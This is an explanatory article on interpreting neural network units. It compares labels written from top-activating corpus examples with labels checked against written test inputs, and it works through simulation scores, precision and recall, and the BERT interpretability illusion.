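# Explaining Neural Network Units: Top-Activating Corpus Examples Versus Synthesized Test Inputs

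## Units, activations and the two kinds of evidence

A neural network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. A common method is to take one internal quantity at a time, find which inputs make it large, and give it a short description, such as "airplanes" or "Korean text". Researchers either search a large collection of existing text or images for the inputs that produce the highest values, or write new inputs and measure how each one affects the quantity. The two approaches can give different results, and anyone who relies on the description then needs to know how far to trust it.

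### Units and their activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that produces a single number, called the unit's activation, for a given input. Neurons are units, and so are weighted sums of neurons, which researchers call directions. An attention head, the component of a language model that moves information between words, is not a unit because it outputs a list of numbers.

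In a vision model, the typical unit is a convolutional filter (or channel), a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a separate activation at each. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They compared the regions where each filter's activation was in its top 1 percent with the outlines of objects in the picture. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the training data contained no airplane label. Applying one fixed threshold to this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent.

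A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation at each token. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, 2025) score a whole sentence by the unit's highest activation at any token, since a unit may have a high activation on one word and zero on the rest.

Unlike unit 150, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that activates on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web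 page). One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so that any one neuron belongs to many combinations.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the model under study. Write **x** for the list of numbers in that layer at one token. The SAE approximates it as

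**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + f₃(**x**)**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and each f is the activation of one SAE feature. Training penalizes two things at once, the error of the approximation and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most of the f values to zero, so that only a few features are active at a time. An SAE feature, then, is a learned direction in the model's internal state, from a set in which few are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a commercial model of the company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer.

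A neuron is part of the model itself, whereas an SAE feature is computed by a separate network from all the neurons in a layer, and a different SAE on the same layer can give different features. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some basic sense made of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many SAE features are still polysemantic, activating on several distinct patterns.

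### What an explanation is for

An explanation describes in words what activates a unit or what the unit does. A short explanation is called a label. Oikarinen and colleagues say that an explanation about inputs should approximate the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. A reader who has only the text should be able to tell which inputs activate the unit strongly.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessment, bias detection and model editing as possible uses for such explanations. Bricken and colleagues propose that an auditor could monitor a model for the activation of one particular feature. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, describe an interpretability agent, which is a language model with tools that chooses its own experiments on another model.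 Its operators used it to find units that recognize a dog breed whatever the background, and to look for bias in an image classifier. People also use explanations to search for features. Nobody can read through 34 million features, so a person who wants the one that governs some behavior searches the labels, and language models now write most labels for the same reason. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used their explanations to choose features for steering, which means changing a unit's activation during a run to see how the model's output changes. They chose better features than an earlier filtering method did.

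A wrong label causes a different problem in each of these uses. If the label is too narrow, a search misses the unit, and an engineer who switches the unit off also disrupts behavior the label doesn't cover. If the label is too broad, a monitor based on the unit fails to detect some of the inputs it was meant to catch.

### One unit, seen both ways

An invented example makes the two procedures concrete. Suppose a language model contains a unit of unknown meaning. A researcher runs the model over a corpus, a fixed collection of text, and lists the sentences with the highest activations:

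- "The 7:45 to Leeds leaves from platform 2."
- "Passengers for the 18:10 should board now."
- "We apologize for the delay to the 9:32 to York."

Each of these is an exemplar, a corpus input used as evidence of what a unit responds to. They are top exemplars because they are at the top of the ranking. The obvious label is "train departures". Exemplar labelling means writing the label from such a list, without using new inputs.

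The label fits every line, but so do three others: clock times, rail travel in general, and digits with a colon between them. The four properties occur together in this corpus, and the researcher did not control that. Reading the list is observation, and when properties always occur together, observation alone cannot show which of them activates the unit.

The researcher then writes new sentences. Some are positive tests, which should activate the unit if the explanation is right. Others are boundary tests, which are close to the described concept but should not activate the unit.

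| New sentence | If the label is "train departures" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "The 6:20 to Bristol is boarding now." | active | 9.0 |
| "The train to Leeds leaves from platform 2." | active | 0.0 |
| "The dentist can see you at 7:45." | inactive | 8.1 |
| "The bus to Leeds leaves from stop 2." | inactive | 0.0 |

The second sentence is the top exemplar without the time, and the activation drops to zero. The sentence about the dentist keeps the time but removes the train, and the activation stays high. The researcher therefore replaces the explanation "train departures" with "clock times". This is an experiment on the input because the researcher decides what changes and what stays the same. Active testing means generating or editing inputs to check an explanation, and revising it after seeing the activations.

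Real units show the same pattern. *Feature Visualization* (2017) compares corpus images with images that a computer adjusts, step by step, to raise a neuron's activation. The corpus images suggest that one neuron detects baseballs, but the adjusted image suggests stripes. Another neuron might detect clouds or just fluffiness. In a language model, Han and colleagues tested an SAE feature that the public database Neuronpedia describes as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so they narrowed the explanation to "can't".

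Recall and precision measure what went wrong with "train departures". Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the unit. In the table, two sentences activate the unit and the label covers one of them, so recall is one half. The label also covers one sentence that doesn't activate the unit, so precision is one half too.

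On the list of top exemplars, the same label has perfect recall. Its precision is also 1, but any label's would be, because every input on the list activates the unit. A label can therefore be far too broad and still fit every top exemplar. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that activates on pets. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1, and only "pet" scores 1 on both.

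Suppose the invented unit actually responds to digits on either side of a colon. All four sentences in the table are consistent with "clock times", so a researcher who stopped there would have kept a wrong label, with experiments that seemed to support it. The researcher could have found the mistake by also testing "She read John 3:16 aloud", which gives an activation of 7.4, and "Dinner is at half past seven", which gives 0.0. That would have required thinking of a Bible verse, but the corpus ranking might well have included scripture references further down, below the timetables.

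According to Olah and colleagues, an image built to activate a neuron establishes a causal link, while corpus examples test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it also reacts to a second kind of input. *Feature Visualization* adds that a corpus lets researchers examine the whole range of activations, whereas optimization tends to produce a single extreme case.

### Two meanings of "causal"

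Researchers use the word "causal" in that claim for two different experiments. One changes the input and measures the unit's activation, while the other keeps the input fixed, changes the activation, and measures the model's output. Taking "7:45" out of the sentence about Leeds is the first kind, and it shows that the digits cause the activation. To test whether the activation affects the output, a researcher would give the model an unaltered sentence, force the unit to zero or to a high value, and see whether the predicted next words change, for example whether "a.m." becomes more likely.

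Authors seldom say which experiment they mean by "causal". Han and colleagues use "causal validity" for whether text written from an explanation activates the feature, which concerns the feature's inputs. Bau and colleagues use "causal role" for a unit's effect on the output, which they measured by forcing units to zero. Zeroing the four units that mattered most for ski resorts (detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees) reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

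Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between "encoded" and "used". A neuron may encode years, in that it activates on them reliably. To test whether the model uses the neuron, they propose running a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replacing the neuron's activation with the one from a run with a different year. If the model gets the year from this neuron, its answer should change accordingly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a similar criticism of vision research, arguing that a match between a unit and a concept does not establish that the unit plays the role of that concept in the network's decision.

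The inputs that activate a feature can also differ in content from the outputs it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a feature that activates on sentences about business and financial competition but pushes the model toward the concept of war when amplified. Both facts are needed to recognize it as a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Liu and colleagues judged the input and output descriptions non-equivalent for 70.7 percent of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. Some features have almost no usable input description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern.

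So neither top exemplars nor written tests, however good, show how a unit affects the output. In the narrower task of describing what activates a unit, active testing corrected one label for the timetable unit but lent false support to another. The question is when active testing corrects the errors of exemplar labelling and when it adds new ones.

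## Labelling a unit from its top corpus examples

Most labels in public databases come from exemplar labelling, which follows the same steps for a neuron in an image classifier and an SAE feature in a chatbot. Researchers rank the inputs in a corpus by activation, take the top few, and mark the tokens or image regions where the activation was high. A person or a model then names what the marked parts have in common, and researchers score that name on further inputs.

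### Early versions for images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) takes the names from a fixed list. Its corpus, Broden, combines image collections in which people had already outlined and named objects, object parts, materials and textures. A unit's mask consists of the 0.5 percent of image positions where its activation is highest. The method compares this mask with the outlines of every concept in Broden, much as the later study of the airplane unit did. It scores each concept by intersection over union, which is the area that the mask and outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, with both areas summed over the corpus. The highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label if its score is above 0.04.

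That is a lenient standard, so the researchers also had people rate the labels. Raters looked at the 15 image patches with the highest activations and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could describe, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels, because Broden had few words for the simple colors and textures found there. The method cannot label a unit correctly if the unit's concept is missing from the list. It called one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

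*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with free text. Its method, MILAN, represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask over the active region. People described 20,000 units from seven vision models, three people to a unit, and the researchers trained a captioning model on these descriptions. Left to itself, such a model tends toward captions that would suit many units. MILAN therefore ranks each candidate description d of an exemplar set E by

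log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

where the first probability is that of a person describing these regions with d, and the second is that of a person using d for any unit at all. Suppose the captioning model gives "outdoor scenes" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.05, so that plain captioning would choose "outdoor scenes". If people use the first phrase for 8 percent of all units and the second for 0.01 percent, the scores are −1.80 and −1.15, and the specific phrase wins.

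MILAN scored 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions on one classifier, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. It still made errors that a person could easily see by looking at the pictures. For example, it left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. An interpretability agent later outperformed MILAN.

### The OpenAI pipeline for language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, fully automated the procedure for text. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 both as the explainer, which writes an explanation of each neuron, and as the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from that explanation.

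*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data. For each neuron, the pipeline found the five excerpts with the highest activation at any single token. (Atkinson and Feucht give different figures, 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) The pipeline then gave GPT-4 a few solved examples from other neurons and a list of the excerpts' tokens, with each line containing a token, a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. GPT-4 answered with a short description.

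Random excerpts would be poor evidence for labelling a neuron because a typical neuron is inactive on most text. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues tried both random and highly activating excerpts and found that the highly activating ones led to better explanations.

The list format takes four times as many tokens as the plain text, and a person would struggle to read it. Lee and colleagues instead gave the explainer the ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the two formats scored about the same (0.121 and 0.124), so the main gain for a strong explainer is the shorter prompt. Most later pipelines show whole sentences with the active tokens marked.

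### A simulation score by hand

The simulator receives the explanation and a new excerpt without its activations, and it predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gives them. For example, if it gives "6" and "10" a probability of one half each, the predicted activation is 8. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

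We use the timetable unit from the first section as an example, with the sentence "The train leaves at 7:45". We count "7:45" as one token to simplify the arithmetic.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "train departures" | Predicted from "clock times" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| train | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| leaves | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7:45 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The real activations have a mean of 2, so their differences from the mean are −2, −2, −2, −2 and 8. The predictions from "train departures" have a mean of 3 and differences of −3, 2, 2, −3 and 2. Multiplying the two rows token by token gives 6, −4, −4, 6 and 16, which add up to 20. The correlation divides this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, here 80 and 30:

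20 / √(80 × 30) = 0.41

For "clock times" the differences are −2, −2, −2, 0 and 6, the products add up to 60, and the sum of squares is 48:

60 / √(80 × 48) = 0.97

In the first section, the list of top sentences could not distinguish "train departures" from "clock times". The activations at single tokens can, because a simulator given "train departures" predicts activity on "train" and "leaves", where there is none. They can't distinguish "clock times" from the unit's true description, digits on either side of a colon, because both give the same predictions on this sentence. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that halved every prediction would get the same score.

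In practice, the calculation pools the tokens of many excerpts that were not given to the explainer. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. The top-activating excerpts ensure that the unit is active somewhere, and the random ones lower the score of a label so broad that the simulator predicts activity everywhere.

Most neurons' explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. OpenAI reports on its summary page of the same title that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons are not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones. Even high scores call for caution, since Huang and colleagues later found high error rates among the explanations that the method rated most confidently.

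A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern or that the neuron has no simple pattern. Bills and colleagues tested the second possibility by searching for directions (weighted sums of neurons) that are easier to explain. They alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit the explanation better. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score for such directions in layer 10 was 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search maximized the score used to judge it, some of the gain may be specific to the simulator. But *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later reported much higher scores for SAE features than for neurons, without any such search, so polysemantic neurons probably account for a good part of the early failures.

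### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the research group EleutherAI built an open pipeline that replaces simulation with two yes-or-no tasks for a language model scorer.

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a handful of excerpts, then predicts which excerpts activate the unit. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones where the unit is active. The wrongly marked excerpts also activate the unit, but their marks are on other tokens.

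The timetable unit shows why the pipeline uses both detection and fuzzing tests. Suppose a detection test contains "The train leaves at 7:45", which activates the unit, and "Add two eggs and stir", which does not. A scorer would sort them correctly with either "train departures" or "clock times" as the explanation. A fuzzing test might present the first sentence twice, once as "The train leaves at **7:45**" and once as "The **train** leaves at 7:45". Only "clock times" gives the scorer a reason to reject the second version. An explanation that names the right tokens but omits the context they need to activate the unit has the opposite problem. It can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common.

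For its main comparisons, the open pipeline scores each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. It takes ten activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. To check whether the scores agree with human judgment, the researchers had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. On this small sample, fuzzing and detection agreed with people about as well as simulation did, though they use less compute.

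Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With 100 test excerpts per feature and the open model Llama 70B as the scorer, detection costs an estimated $588 for 100,000 features and fuzzing $676. Simulation costs $3,600 if the simulator handles all tokens of an excerpt at once, and $18,700 if it goes token by token. Handling them all at once requires the simulator's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of the best commercial models do not release.

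Llama 3.1 70B also writes the explanations. It receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each excerpt. The excerpts can be the top ones or a sample from the whole activation range. The next section discusses this choice. Writing the labels costs an estimated $200 per million features, far less than checking them. At the rate above, detection alone would cost $5,880 per million.

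### Labels in current use

Most people see such labels on Neuronpedia, where each feature's page shows its top excerpts and one or more explanations. One typical page draws on 16,384 text passages of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens. The site began with *oai_token-act-pair*, its adaptation of the OpenAI method to other models. Its own shorter method, *np_max-act*, gives the explainer the most active token and the 24 tokens around it, and requires a concise answer. A variant, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most, so its labels combine evidence about inputs and outputs. In May 2025 the site changed its version of the OpenAI prompt to tell the explainer to leave out filler such as "phrases related to".

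A label depends enough on the method and the model that writes it that a reader needs to know both before relying on it. For one unit in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows two labels made with the same method. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the unit responds to words for personal names or locations. GPT-5 wrote that it responds to mentions of a particular NBA player and to sequences of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score. Users can request new labels, so the labels for neighboring units may come from different models and years.

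By 2026 Neuronpedia was also trying out labels made without corpus examples. A forum post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, explains that the site feeds the feature's direction into a model that Anthropic trained to put a language model's internal states into words. Neuronpedia calls the procedure "super unscientific" because that model learned to describe whole internal states, not single features.

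Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the interpretability organization Transluce, still used exemplars but focused on choosing among many candidate labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model. Their corpus combined a million chat conversations with web text so that neurons active only in conversation would also get exemplars. The model's neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so each neuron got separate exemplars and a separate label for each direction.

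For each neuron, the explainer writes several candidate labels from different sets of 10 to 20 exemplars. A simulator scores each candidate on 20 other top excerpts and five random ones, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the label. In one case the exemplars were a passage of legal English in capitals, some Russian, some Italian and a software bug report. A candidate describing technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, and one describing mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best candidate, which listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. A pipeline that generated only one candidate could have used any of these three as the label.

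Choi and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, to generate 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned the same model to produce the highest-scoring description directly. The fine-tuned model wrote the labels in the database, generating 25 candidates for each direction of a neuron. In a second round of training, they used this model to train an open model with only 8 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

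On 100 random neurons, the machine-written labels averaged a simulation score of 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert who saw the same exemplars and could revise each description after seeing its score. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could favor the machine. With an ordinary simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, a smaller lead. Both comparisons used mostly top-activating excerpts, so they show only that the machine matches a person on that kind of text.

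### Why the method became the default, and when it costs more

Running a model over a corpus once produces activations for all its neurons. A program can keep only the few excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly, so a single pass provides examples for every unit. The simplest pipelines then need one call to an explainer per unit.

The OpenAI scan used the same 60,000 × 64 = 3.84 million tokens for all 307,200 neurons, or 12.5 tokens per neuron. Written tests have to be designed for each unit, usually over several rounds, because a sentence meant to separate train departures from clock times is of little use for a neuron that responds to Korean.

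Total costs fell quickly as explainers and scorers became cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Transluce paid about $21,000, or roughly $0.046 per neuron, to generate and score its many candidate explanations, not including the corpus scan.

Written test sentences require far fewer tokens than a corpus scan when an auditor cares about only a handful of units. For five neurons, repeating the OpenAI scan would still mean putting 3.84 million tokens through the model, or 768,000 per neuron. Fifty written sentences of 20 tokens for each neuron would total 5,000 tokens. A language model or person has to write those sentences, which adds work, but the auditor can skip the scan. If Neuronpedia or Transluce has already covered the model, exemplars are already available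 and the auditor should start with them.

A private training corpus is a harder problem, since outsiders must scan a substitute that may lack the text a unit responds to. The open pipeline had this problem with an SAE of 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens of a public web corpus, read in passages of 256 tokens, 15 percent of the features never activated. On a different corpus, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent never activated. Using passages of 1,024 tokens, as in training, also reduced the share of inactive features on the first corpus from 15 to 5 percent. A feature that never activates has no exemplars for the explainer to describe. One that activates a few times on the wrong corpus still gets a label, but the label is based on whatever text happened to activate it there.

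## How the top examples mislead

Even a unit that activates often can be mislabeled if its examples come from the wrong corpus. Those examples may be plentiful and fit together well, yet a different corpus can suggest a different label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in BERT, a language model from Google.

### One neuron, three meanings

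The researchers ran BERT on 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The researchers then ranked 58,645 Wikipedia sentences by their activation of the same neuron in the same model. The top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

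Any of these lists would support a confident label, and the three labels have nothing to do with each other.

To find out whether neuron 221 was an exception, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, again from Wikipedia, and set up a blind comparison. BERT's last layer describes each sentence with 768 numbers, each treated here as a neuron. A random direction is a sum of these numbers with random weights. Two annotators noted any pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

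| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns included military conflict, population statistics and flirtation. On average, they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random sets in which annotators saw a pattern. Neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, so neuron 221 was fairly typical.

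### Where the patterns come from

Each sentence can be pictured as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each neuron or random direction as an arrow through that space. The top sentences for a neuron or direction are the points furthest along its arrow.

Each corpus occupies its own part of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from the 768 numbers with high accuracy. The furthest Quora question along an arrow is therefore far from the furthest sentence from a novel, and the two need not share a topic. Their activations can also differ considerably. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus had lower activations than any of the ten from the other.

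That explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there are patterns at all. The researchers attribute the patterns to local clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far edge of a corpus in almost any direction is likely to hold a group of similar sentences. To test this, they compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets of distances were more alike for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for directions without one (0.010). Both scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1, so the test shows that clustering contributes but doesn't establish how much.

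The patterns persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 10 percent of questions, which suggests that a few odd sentences alone did not produce the effect. Such sentences did appear often among the top examples. The most isolated 1 percent of questions filled 48 percent of all the top places, and one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons.

The third proposed cause is annotator error. One annotator reported patterns at a rate of 56 percent and another at 92 percent, which suggests that annotators imagined some of the patterns. But this can't be the main cause, since pairs of annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14 percent of the random sets.

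Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that works from any starting point. If mathematics were global, moving in that direction would always make sentences about mathematics more common. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only within the region of one corpus. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction. The top examples look the same in all three cases, but only a global concept justifies using the label on new text.

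Some global concepts do exist in BERT. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a corpus's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is far more than the roughly one in 13 million expected by chance if the corpora were independent, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in a single corpus held in all four. The tokens with the most trends were mainly common words such as "can", "is" and "that".

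### Why the random directions matter most

If only the neurons had shown patterns, a researcher could say that neuron 221 is polysemantic and responds to song meanings, dated events and people emptying their pockets. The researcher would then need to collect more lists of top examples and write a longer label.

The random directions undermine this reading. No part of the model corresponds to them, yet both annotators saw a pattern in 82 percent of the lists for these directions. A clear pattern in a list of top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the list came from a neuron rather than a random direction. It shows only that BERT keeps similar sentences together, which happens in every direction. Labels are usually justified by arguing that a unit must represent whatever its exemplars have in common, but the same argument would work equally well for a meaningless direction.

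In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported much the same for image classifiers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for a random direction shared features just as clear, such as a loop at the lower left. The researchers saw the same in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. They concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole and not to single units. Their evidence was a few rows of images for readers to judge, with no blind annotators and no count. But Bau and colleagues later found, using Network Dissection, that far fewer units in an AlexNet layer matched a named concept after the layer was randomly rotated. Single units in vision networks may well be more meaningful than random directions, but similar top images aren't enough to show it.

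The BERT result also has limits. Its 768 numbers are a layer's output, with one set per sentence. The GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI labelled are inside a layer, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. That is some reason to expect a single neuron, but not an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons, to have its own meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally and left activations at single tokens for later work. The figure for a current chat model probably won't be exactly 82 percent, but anyone who cites readable exemplars as evidence about a unit should also show what random directions give in the same layer.

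### Do SAE features escape the problem?

SAE features should do better than random directions because training selects them, and their labels score much better than neuron labels. But recent work shows that the features' top examples can still mislead in several ways.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main findings of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but they found it hard to tell features on similar themes apart and saw unusual activation behavior, including the case in their title. "Coffee" and "coffin" share only their first four letters, so someone who reads ten top examples about coffee has no reason to check for coffins. This single case can't show how common such features are. Bricken and colleagues, whom Ronge and colleagues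 quote, had already warned that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

Other features have gaps that their top exemplars don't show. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) discuss one such fault, called feature absorption, in *DECODE*, a system that helps experts check SAE features and their labels. An absorbed feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, and a different feature activates on those instead. For example, a feature for dog breeds might be inactive on poodles. Its top exemplars would show terriers and beagles, and the label "dog breeds" would fit them all, because a list of active inputs leaves out those on which the feature is inactive. Kim and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of features that divide a concept without any sensible boundary, such as two features that each activate on an arbitrary half of mathematical vocabulary. Each feature looks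 fine alone, so their system has experts compare similar features side by side.

There is also some direct evidence that labels can score well but fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to a feature's exemplars and counted how many activated the feature. It shows eight features that scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability but did not activate on any of their new passages. For three of them, the way the passages were written may be to blame, since they opened immediately with the text that was supposed to activate the feature. The other five are too few to show how common the problem is.

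The features may also not belong to the model at all. If they do, a second SAE trained on the same layer from a different random start should find them again. Delisle and Tan (2026) ran this test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, counting two features as the same if their directions were close. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They traced the excess to one direction with extremely large activations, which each SAE builds from a different set of features. Handling that direction separately raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73 and 99.5 percent, depending on the model, but the share across all features stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

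So roughly a third to a half of the features in these SAEs depend on the random initialization. These features were all trained to help reconstruct the layer's activations, so they aren't random directions. But a readable list of top examples is no better evidence that the model uses such a feature than it was for the random directions in BERT.

### What happens below the top twenty

A list of top exemplars also leaves out most of the inputs that activate the unit. Suppose a unit's 20 top exemplars are all recipes, so the label "recipes" fits every one. The unit might still be active on 800 inputs that aren't recipes, and on only 200 of the 400 recipes in the corpus.

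- Recall is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2, because the label covers only a fifth of the inputs that activate the unit.
- Precision is 200 / 400 = 0.5, because half of the recipes leave the unit inactive.
- F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29.

Such a unit might respond to instructions given one after another, as in "chop the onions, then fry them". Recipes are full of these, so they fill the top of the ranking. Instructions for furniture assembly, first aid and software installation appear further down. The 200 inactive recipes might just list ingredients. Someone who read only the top 20 examples would see neither these recipes nor the other kinds of instructions.

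Scoring the label can also fail to reveal the error if the test uses the same kind of text. Suppose the corpus has 100,000 inputs and a detection test mixes the 20 top exemplars with 20 random inactive inputs. Only about one in 500 inactive inputs is a recipe, so the label "recipes" would almost certainly sort all 40 correctly and get a perfect score, even though its true F1 is 0.29.

Some published scores cover only text that strongly activates the neuron. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) converted neurons of a small language model into graphs that predict which tokens activate them. Each graph was built from half of a neuron's top 20 excerpts and tested on the other half, and the neuron counted as active only above half of its maximum activation. Even on this favorable text, the average F1 for active tokens fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the sixth and last. The paper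 acknowledges that it excludes weaker activations, so its scores don't show how well the graphs would predict them.

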